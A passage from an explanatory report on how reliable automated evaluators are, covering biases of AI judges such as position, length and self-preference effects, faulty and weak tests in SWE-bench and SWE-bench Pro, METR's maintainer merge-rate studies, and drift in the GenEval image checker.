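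The form of the input can matter as much as its resolution. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on writing programs that animate physical scenes, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. Each scene has 4 to 12 questions about what the animation should show. The paper compares two judges, both using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of which received the rendered video and the other only the code. An animation passed only if the judge answered "true" to every question.

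The test used 2,136 successfully rendered animations by the model DeepSeek-R1. Two doctoral students in computer vision provided the reference labels by assessing whether each video visibly reproduced the motion in the description. They did not assess whether the physics was numerically right. They agreed on 87 per cent of the videos and settled the rest by discussion.

| | Good animations | Bad animations |
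|---|---|---|
| Video judge passes | 613 | 108 (false accepts) |
| Video judge fails | 152 (false rejects) | 1,263 |
| Code-only judge passes | 266 | 162 (false accepts) |
| Code-only judge fails | 499 (false rejects) | 1,209 |

The video judge agreed with the reference labels on 87.8 per cent of the animations and the code-only judge on 69.1 per cent. Since 64.2 per cent of the animations were bad, a judge that failed every animation would have agreed with the labels almost as often as the code-only judge did. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the table, is 0.73 for the video judge and 0.25 for the code-only judge.

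The code-only judge erred mostly by rejecting good animations. It rejected 65 per cent of them, while the video judge rejected 20 per cent. The code-only judge also had the higher false accept rate, at 11.8 per cent against 7.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of code-only judging to optimism, because a model that reads code may assume that the code produces the intended motion, but this would explain only the false accepts.

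Some of this difference may come from the judging protocol. The code-only judge had to answer two extra questions: whether the code appeared to run and whether it appeared to save a video. Every program in the test had produced a video, so a "false" to either question was always wrong and could only add rejections. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of seeing the video. The reference labels may also slightly favour the video judge, because the annotators, whose tasks included checking judges' predictions against the videos, may have seen some of those predictions.

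The video judge still makes errors when it has the right input. In 36 per cent of the disagreements that Wang and colleagues analysed, the judge matched objects in the video to the wrong objects in the description. In another 19 per cent, important motion took place outside the frame and the judge treated it as visible.

A judge's ratings may also depend little on the image it receives. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models rate, from 1 to 10, written answers to questions about images, then rate them again with each image replaced by a black one. The questions needed the image, so the ratings should have dropped. The study measured the drop as a share of the largest possible one, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19. With an unrelated image instead of a black one, the first two models both scored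 about 0.96, but GPT-5.1 scored only 0.30. A judge whose ratings barely change when the image is missing is unlikely to catch a violation that appears only in the image.

### Agreement with people

MDMR-Bench provides a recent measure of how well visual judges match human verdicts. Zheng and colleagues took 200 of its 2,390 cases and collected one output per case from each of four generators. Five annotators answered checklist questions while viewing the instruction, the reference images and the output, without knowing which generator had produced it. The majority answer served as the reference label for each of the 5,924 decisions.

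| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.853 | 0.642 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.854 | 0.618 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.849 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.800 | 0.472 |

The two figures for Gemini-3-Pro imply that chance agreement was about 59 per cent, as one would expect if the judge and the annotators each answered "yes" about 71 per cent of the time. The judge disagreed with the annotators' majority answer on about 870 questions, but neither figure shows how many of these were false accepts. The annotators agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.88.

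These figures are for single questions, but a hard verdict on a whole output usually requires answering several. If errors were independent, a judge that agrees with people on 85.3 per cent of single questions would agree with them on all three of the flat's constraints only 62 per cent of the time.

Five auditors examined 2,962 of the questions and found only 37 that were incorrect, ambiguous or unanswerable. They did not check for missing questions.

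The choice of judge also affects the scores. The generator GPT-Image-2 scored 84.5 per cent on Minimality with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge and 76.6 per cent with GPT-5.4. The same three generators came top under both judges, but the next three changed places. For most aspects, four models used as judges agreed substantially more when they answered a checklist of yes/no questions than when they gave a score.

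A convincing explanation from a judge is weak evidence that its verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences between pairs of text responses in seven languages and tested twelve judges on them. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, readers who saw only the judge's explanation could identify its verdict in 87 per cent of cases, so an explanation can be consistent with a wrong verdict. Agreement between judges can also mislead. The five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people, and a majority vote among them did no better than the best single judge. Each human preference came from one annotator and was then reviewed, so some apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

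### Known biases

The order in which a judge sees two outputs often affects its verdict, though it should not. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested judges of edited images. One judge, Qwen3.5, changed 10.5 per cent of its verdicts when it repeated the same comparisons, and 60.9 per cent when the order of the images was swapped. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping two text responses reversed 55.4 per cent of verdicts across a panel of older open models. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate above 50 per cent. If a judge picks response A with probability p regardless of the order, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most a half.

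Stronger models are usually less affected by the order of the options. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept about 87 per cent of their verdicts when the order was swapped, while Qwen2.5-7B kept only 31 per cent. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found that a visual judge with 4 billion parameters favoured the first image listed, while one with 8 billion from the same family had almost no such bias. The favoured position also varies. *VisionQ* (2026) found that a small Gemma model favoured the last option, and reduced this bias by training the model on the same options in rotated orders.

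The common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the images. *GenArena* (2026) does this for every pair, forces a choice each time, and records a win only if the same image is chosen both times, and a tie otherwise. This prevents a judge that always picks the first image from affecting the ranking, but it also discards many comparisons, and the remaining verdicts can still be wrong.

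Length is another source of bias. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, ten of the twelve judges favoured the longer response more often than people did. On average, judges chose it in 64.9 per cent of comparisons and people in 60.2 per cent. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response at almost the same rate when the two responses were of similar length, but the gap reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length itself may not have caused the gap.

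Judges also tend to favour outputs from their own model family. This is harder to measure because a family's outputs may be better. Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, but Qwen's responses were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. The researchers then compared different judges' support for the same responses, for example checking whether the Qwen judge supported Qwen's responses more than the other three judges did. By this second measure, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average over all four families was 6.7. An earlier study, *Play Favorites* (2025), also found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families.

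Asking a judge yes/no questions about a single output removes the effect of option order, but not the judge's preference for its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, into questions for twelve judges. A program can determine the right answers, so the researchers could compare each judge's false accept rate on its own outputs with its rate on those of unrelated models. Eleven of the twelve judges had a higher rate on their own outputs, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The judges answered 9 to 19 per cent of these questions incorrectly.

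The effect was clearer on coding problems, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass each unit test. GPT-5's false accept rate was 20 times as high for its own programs as for other models' programs. But it answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly overall, so the ratio is probably large because its rate for other models' programs was very low.

Such a preference distorts comparisons between generators even when every question is objective. Suppose a judge passes 15 per cent of bad outputs from its own model family and 10 per cent of those from other families. If 70 per cent of each generator's outputs are bad, its own family will appear 3.5 percentage points better, even though the generators are equally good.

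### What judges can assess that rules cannot

Despite these weaknesses, judges can respond to properties that nobody has turned into a measurement. A floor plan can meet all three of the client's constraints even though the only way to the bathroom is through someone's bedroom. A validator will pass this plan unless someone has written a rule against that layout. A judge given the plan and asked whether the flat would work as a home may flag the problem.

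The Minimality aspect of MDMR-Bench systematically checks for changes that the user did not request, which nobody could list in advance. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 90.3 per cent on Following but only 56.8 on Minimality, because it often carried out the instruction but also altered parts of the image that should have stayed the same. Composition questions cover coherence, such as whether light and shadow are consistent across objects taken from different photographs. Other cases test whether the generator can infer intent. For example, the reference images might show an object before and after a change, and the generator has to infer that it should apply the same change to something else.

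Style is harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions do not capture artistic preference or cultural nuance well. In *TASTE* (2026), six open visual models chose between pairs of graphic designs and matched the majority of professional designers only 51 to 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. Depending on the model, the position of the images determined the verdict in 44 to 87 per cent of pairs. Even when a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it matched the designers only 55 to 66 per cent of the time. Larger proprietary models may do better, but a judge that can answer a question about style does not necessarily share designers' taste. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges favoured outputs from their own model families most on naturalness and overall quality, which were the study's most subjective criteria and the ones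 a program is least able to check.

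## When do validators reject good outputs or accept bad ones?

A validator can be wrong, even though its verdict does not depend on which model wrote an output or on the order of two options. The best evidence of how often validators are wrong comes from software tests, because engineers have repeatedly checked the tests' verdicts by hand. Much of this work concerns SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which language models try to fix problems in real software projects.

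### How a past code change becomes a test suite

Someone who finds a bug in an open-source project usually describes it in a report called an issue. A developer then proposes a code change, or patch, in a pull request, often with tests that the old code fails and the new code passes. If the maintainers approve the patch, they merge it into the project.

SWE-bench (2023) turns this history into tasks. A model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that then run on the patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the problem. Tests in the second set, called regression tests, pass both before and after the original fix, so a failure suggests that the patch has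 broken something else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to confirm that one particular patch worked. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution or catch every mistake someone else might make, so the same suite can reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones.

In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, a date selector crashes when a request contains a very large year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) explain in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the issue requires only that the selector not crash, but the test requires the exact output "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

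In the second, Django must pass a database password to another program as text. The original patch converts the password to text first, but the test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

### Tests that reject working code

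In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best scores had reached about 80 per cent and were rising slowly, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

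| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A patch that uses another name fails immediately. |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | The original patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three. |
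| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate of faulty tasks would be 16 per cent. This choice also left few weak tests for the engineers to find, because weak tests are easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. An overly strict test can thus reject a correct solution that differs from the original fix and pass one that a model remembers from training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified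 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), it used an automated filter to examine the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks' code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

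Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, some had misleading descriptions, and some had descriptions that left out requirements the tests enforced. A fourth group had tests that checked too little, which was the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. OpenAI advised developers to examine SWE-bench Pro results carefully and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

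The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3 per cent. A model that passed every sound task and every task with weak tests, but no others, would have reached only about 75 to 77 per cent, depending on the review. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some tasks whose faults should have made them harder. It may have guessed the missing details, worked them out from the surrounding code, or remembered them.

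Aggarwal and Hu tested whether model judges could find overly strict tests without a large team of engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and rated whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. A task was flagged only if both models rated its tests too strict. This method flagged 89 per cent of tasks that earlier audits had found too strict, and 4 per cent of tasks that annotators had approved and nearly all leading submissions had solved. It flagged 23 per cent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 per cent of its flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others.

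That difference could mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions, and 61 per cent passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, so as a control they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 patches that had failed those tests, 29 per cent now passed. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61 per cent are probably faulty in the same way. If all of the 61 per cent were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks.

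A study published in March 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found far fewer false rejects. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 SWE-bench Verified issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and a maintainer may turn down a working patch for reasons such as poor style.

As models improve, a growing share of the outputs that a validator fails will be good ones. The floor plan checker described earlier failed 590 of 1,000 plans, of which only 30, or 5 per cent, were good. If 90 per cent of the plans had been good instead of 30 per cent, the same checker would have failed only 170, of which 90, or 53 per cent, would have been good. This fits Aggarwal and Hu's results, in which the judges flagged 85 per cent of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5 per cent of those that at least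 nine in ten solved.

### Tests that pass faulty code

To find weak tests, researchers have to start with patches that passed. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 such patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and used a language model to strengthen the tests in two stages. First, the model wrote tests for code that the original patch affected but the existing tests never ran. It then wrote patches with deliberate mistakes and added tests to reject the ones that still passed.

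The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8 per cent) and lowered scores by 14.6 percentage points on average. The first stage alone lowered them by 11.3 points. The leading submission dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and from first place to fifth. A test that runs a faulty line of code reveals the mistake only if it also compares the result with the correct one.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed less common ones. The rest had smaller errors, such as the wrong data type. The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which lowered scores on those tasks by 16.5 points on average. SWE-bench Pro was much harder than SWE-bench Verified at the time, so a benchmark with difficult tasks can still have weak tests.

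Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks depended on details of the original patch, and they corrected those tests before calculating the results above. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, points out that adding tests can never increase the number of patches that pass if the patches stay the same. Extra tests can therefore remove false accepts but not false rejects.

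Even the password example is open to dispute, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. A patch that cannot handle them is faulty only if Django should allow them, and someone has to decide that before a test can enforce it.

This problem is greater when researchers treat the original patch as the standard. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three systems. According to the counts in Wu and colleagues' audit, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the developers' available tests instead of only the benchmark's selection, and 260 behaved differently from the original patch on newly generated tests. The researchers inspected 77 of those 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

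*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, counts such differences as errors. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 85.0 per cent of its patches passed. An AI auditor then searched for tests that the original patch passed and Claude's patch failed. Only 58.2 per cent of the 500 patches also passed the audit, which therefore rejected 32 per cent of those that had initially passed. Some of these rejections may reflect a legitimate choice by the model, because 51 cases were undecided.

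Ma and colleagues also measured how much incomplete task descriptions lower models' scores. They used the original patches and hidden tests to write a formal specification of each task's required behaviour. With this specification, Claude passed the original tests on 95.1 per cent of tasks on average. The specification also showed which parts of the code to change, but that information alone raised the score only from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from knowing what the patch was supposed to do.

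False accepts and false rejects partly cancel out in a benchmark's total score. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of leading submissions by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the median submission's score by up to 9 points. But the errors affect some submissions more than others, so rankings also change. The stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 submissions in the first study, and the looser tests changed the rank of 28 out of 30 in the second.

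### Working code that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers look at more than whether a patch works because they also have to read it, document it and maintain it for years. METR has twice compared test results with this broader standard.

In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including 4 that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without further work.

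| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated the two groups fairly well on the main function, which they were meant to check. Passing made little difference on everything else, although four patches are too few to draw a firm conclusion. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge. Both projects are large and have high standards, and METR notes that agents might do better in projects that expect less documentation and testing.

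In the larger March 2026 study, four real maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell them which pull requests came from AI. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent. People disagree even about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

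METR used the human-written patches as a baseline and divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment.

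METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 patches, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 68 per cent baseline runs from 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, mainly because these patches did not fix the issue, broke other code, were too long, or did not follow the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 had about the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

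METR lists several limitations. The maintainers could not use the automatic checks they normally rely on, the issues were old, and the reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered one benchmark and one agent setup. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it considered only models that were the best at their release.

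Another objection is that the agents had only one attempt. The human patches in the baseline were final versions, and human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment on it. An agent could probably fix many of the problems, such as missing documentation, if someone pointed them out. METR accepts this and says its results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Neither study tested whether agents could revise their patches successfully.

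The objection is a good reason not to conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. But most of the patches that passed the tests still needed work, regardless of who might have done it.

A maintainer's decision to merge is an imperfect reference label, because some merged patches later need repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects, but the same agent supplied 69.6 per cent of the fixes. This suggests that agents correct much of their own work.

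A test suite that runs on a patch cannot check some of what reviewers want, because it isn't in the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. They said the effort of reviewing an AI-written pull request depended partly on whether the contributor responded to comments and whether someone would take responsibility for the code after the merge.

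### Three causes of a wrong verdict

A validator can appear to give a wrong verdict because it has a bug, its specification is incomplete, or the reader cares about a quality it wasn't meant to test.

A validator has a bug when it applies its own rules incorrectly. SWE-bench, for example, reads the log of a test run to determine which tests passed. Wu and colleagues report that fixing this log reader, without changing the tests, changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. In older research on automatic program repair, one setup for the programming language PHP used the patched version of PHP to help judge its own tests. Differences in the operating system or software version can also make a correct patch fail. The floor plan program that rounded widths before testing them also had this kind of bug.

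In an omission, the program applies its rules correctly, but the rules are incomplete. This can happen in two ways in SWE-bench because the model works from the issue and the validator works from the tests. Faulty patches pass when the tests omit a requirement, as with the numeric password, and correct patches fail when the tests require something the issue doesn't mention, as with the function name in Pylint. Similar gaps lead graders to reject correct mathematical answers written in an unexpected form, and allow generators to exploit a design rule that is missing a clause.

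The remaining cause is that people read too much into a correct verdict. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) notes that a patch can pass its tests and still duplicate logic or use more computing resources than before. If the tests were only meant to establish whether the code works, "pass" is the right verdict, but it doesn't mean the patch is ready to merge. Similarly, a check that covers only corridors is correct to pass a flat with poor light.

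Only bugs and omissions should therefore count as validator errors. Otherwise, the false accept rate would depend on what else each reader wanted, and every validator would fail by some standard. The distinction also affects the remedy. Developers can fix a bug or add a missing rule to the specification, but if the validator already works as intended, they need a separate check for the other quality readers want or a more modest description of what a pass means.

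An omission in a validator's rules counts as a validator error even when the program runs exactly as written, because people rely on the program and its rules together. A test suite meant to check whether an issue has been fixed gives a wrong result if it passes a patch that does not fix it.

The purpose of SWE-bench's tests is less clear. An issue in a real project is arguably resolved only once the maintainers have a patch they can merge, in which case poor documentation would be a failure too. What counts as an error depends on the validator's purpose, so its developers should state that purpose before anyone counts errors. If the tests are meant to check whether a patch works, a maintainer's complaint that it leaves the issue unsolved or breaks other code suggests a false accept, while a complaint about style does not. METR's gap of 24 points includes both kinds of complaint, so it is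 not the tests' false accept rate. In the August study, none of the four passing patches was ready to merge, but only one had a fault in its main function.

Developers can also widen what a benchmark is meant to measure. For Cognition's coding benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would merge a patch, including design requirements. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. Because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a patch is fit to merge, a patch that passes despite a serious design flaw would be a false accept.

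## How reliable are judges when the constraint must be read from an image?

A checker given a picture has only pixels to work from, whereas a test suite can run the code it checks and a floor plan file lists the corners of every room. "Exactly six drawers" is a simple hard constraint, but before a program can count the drawers in a picture of a dresser, something has to decide which patches of colour are drawer fronts, whether a wide panel with two handles is one drawer or two, and whether a half-hidden drawer counts. Developers leave these decisions to a trained model.

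Researchers have compared both object detectors and vision-language models with human labels, and the results depend heavily on what the picture shows.

### Detection followed by a rule

The best-known checker that combines a detector with rules is GenEval. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, introduced it with 553 short prompts that name one or two objects and sometimes a number, a colour or a position. The detector, Mask2Former, learned from COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 everyday types of object. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.3, and then applies a rule to the rest:

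- **Count:** the number of boxes must equal the number in the prompt, which is always two, three or four. For these prompts the minimum confidence is 0.9, because the detector tended to return many doubtful boxes when an image contained several objects of the same type.
- **Colour:** the program cuts out the object, paints its background grey, and uses CLIP to choose the best match from a list of basic colours.
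- **Position:** the program compares the centres of the two boxes. One object is "left of" another only if the distance between them exceeds a minimum that grows with the size of the boxes.

An image passes only if everything in the prompt passes, and the program gives a reason for each failure.

The detector's confidence limit can decide whether an image passes. Suppose a prompt asks for three apples, the image shows three, and the detector gives them confidences of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88. With its limit of 0.9, GenEval counts two apples and fails the image, but with a limit of 0.85 it would count three and pass it. The developers chose this limit, and it has nothing to do with what the customer asked for, unlike the 0.90 m minimum in the floor plan, which the client chose.

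In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues found that GenEval agreed fairly well with human annotators. They collected five annotations for each of 1,200 images, a third of them existing pictures from the web and the rest from two generators. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91 per cent of the time. CLIPScore, even with the best pass mark for each type of prompt, reached 80 per cent overall and was 22 points behind GenEval on counting. GenEval's detector sometimes merged overlapping objects into one box and had trouble with clip art, and its colour check could go wrong when the background showed through a hole in an object.

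### Why GenEval's scores fell behind

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues) repeated the comparison in December 2025 with eight generators released over three years. Three annotators judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and their majority answer became the reference label.

| Generator, oldest first within each group | GenEval score | Human score | Score from a checker with constant errors |
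|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78.4 |

GenEval's score was 2.4 points above the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. People rated Gemini highest, while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Kamath and colleagues note that papers in this field often report improvements of 2 or 3 points, so an error of this size is serious. GenEval's scores also didn't show that its prompts had become too easy. When the researchers gave more detailed versions of the prompts to Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, people judged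 at least 94.8 per cent of each generator's images correct.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to drift, meaning that newer images look less like the photographs the detector was trained on. Dining tables in COCO, for example, usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. The detector found the table in an image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in one from Bagel.

However, much of the gap would have appeared even if GenEval had not become less accurate. The last column of the table shows the scores of a hypothetical checker that always misjudges 17 per cent of good images and 17 per cent of bad ones, which would fit the 83 per cent agreement in 2023. Like the floor plan checker described earlier, it understates improvements. A true gain of 10 points raises its score by only 6.6 points, so its score falls further behind as generators improve. For every generator,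 its score is within 4 points of GenEval's actual score.

The total scores show that the detector's errors depend on the generator, since people scored Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally but their GenEval scores differed by 6 points. GenEval must have rejected at least 19 per cent of Gemini's good images (17.7 of 93.1), and more if it accepted any bad ones. The total scores do not prove that the detector became less accurate over time.

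A smaller audit also found many doubtful rejections. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that edits or regenerates an image until it passes the system's own checks. GenEval rejected 227 of the resulting images, about a tenth of the total. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, then judged 190 of them to be correct, including 35 of the 41 rejected for a wrong count and all 19 rejected for supposedly missing an object when the prompt asked only for one or two objects.

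GPT-5.5 is itself a judge, so the 190 errors it found are unconfirmed. It also examined only rejected images, so the audit could raise EPIC's score but not lower it. The 84 per cent is the share of GenEval's rejections that GPT-5.5 judged wrong, not the share of good images that GenEval rejected. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and all the images GenEval passed were good, GenEval rejected only about 9 per cent of the good images. Most of its rejections could still be wrong because few of EPIC's images were bad.

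### One question for each part of the prompt

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a judge. It has 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts that Kamath and colleagues call atoms. "A blue sheep playing with three pigs" has five: blue, sheep, playing with, three and pigs. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses a template to write one question per atom, which avoids the gaps that can occur when a language model writes the questions, as in TIFA. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B from September 2025, assigns a probability p to the right answer to each question. For N atoms, Soft-TIFA combines these probabilities in two ways:

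arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean is meant to estimate whether the whole prompt is correct, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the arithmetic mean. Suppose the prompt asks for three pigs but the image shows four, and the judge gives "three" a probability of 0.10 and the other four atoms 0.95 each. The arithmetic mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.61.

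A score of 0.61 is still high for an image that breaks a hard constraint. One violation also lowers the score less when the prompt is longer. With nine atoms at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.76. This may help explain why Soft-TIFA's average geometric mean exceeded the human score for all eight generators. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people passed 31.0 per cent of the images for these prompts, while the average geometric mean was 44.6 per cent.

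Soft-TIFA is better at ranking images. Given a good image and a bad one picked at random, its geometric mean is higher for the good image 94.5 per cent of the time. With the same judge model, the figure was 92.4 per cent for VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, and 91.6 per cent for TIFA. The labels for this test mostly came from one annotator per image, after a pilot in which three annotators all agreed 91 per cent of the time.

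Judges can also become less accurate as image generators change. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). Each model separated good images from bad ones well for generators released before it, but did progressively worse for later ones. Because the three models began to decline at different points, the cause doesn't seem to be that later images were harder to judge. Soft-TIFA's accuracy declined less, perhaps because short questions about single atoms depend less on the overall look of an image, but the researchers warn that it may drift over a longer period.

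### Auditing individual counts

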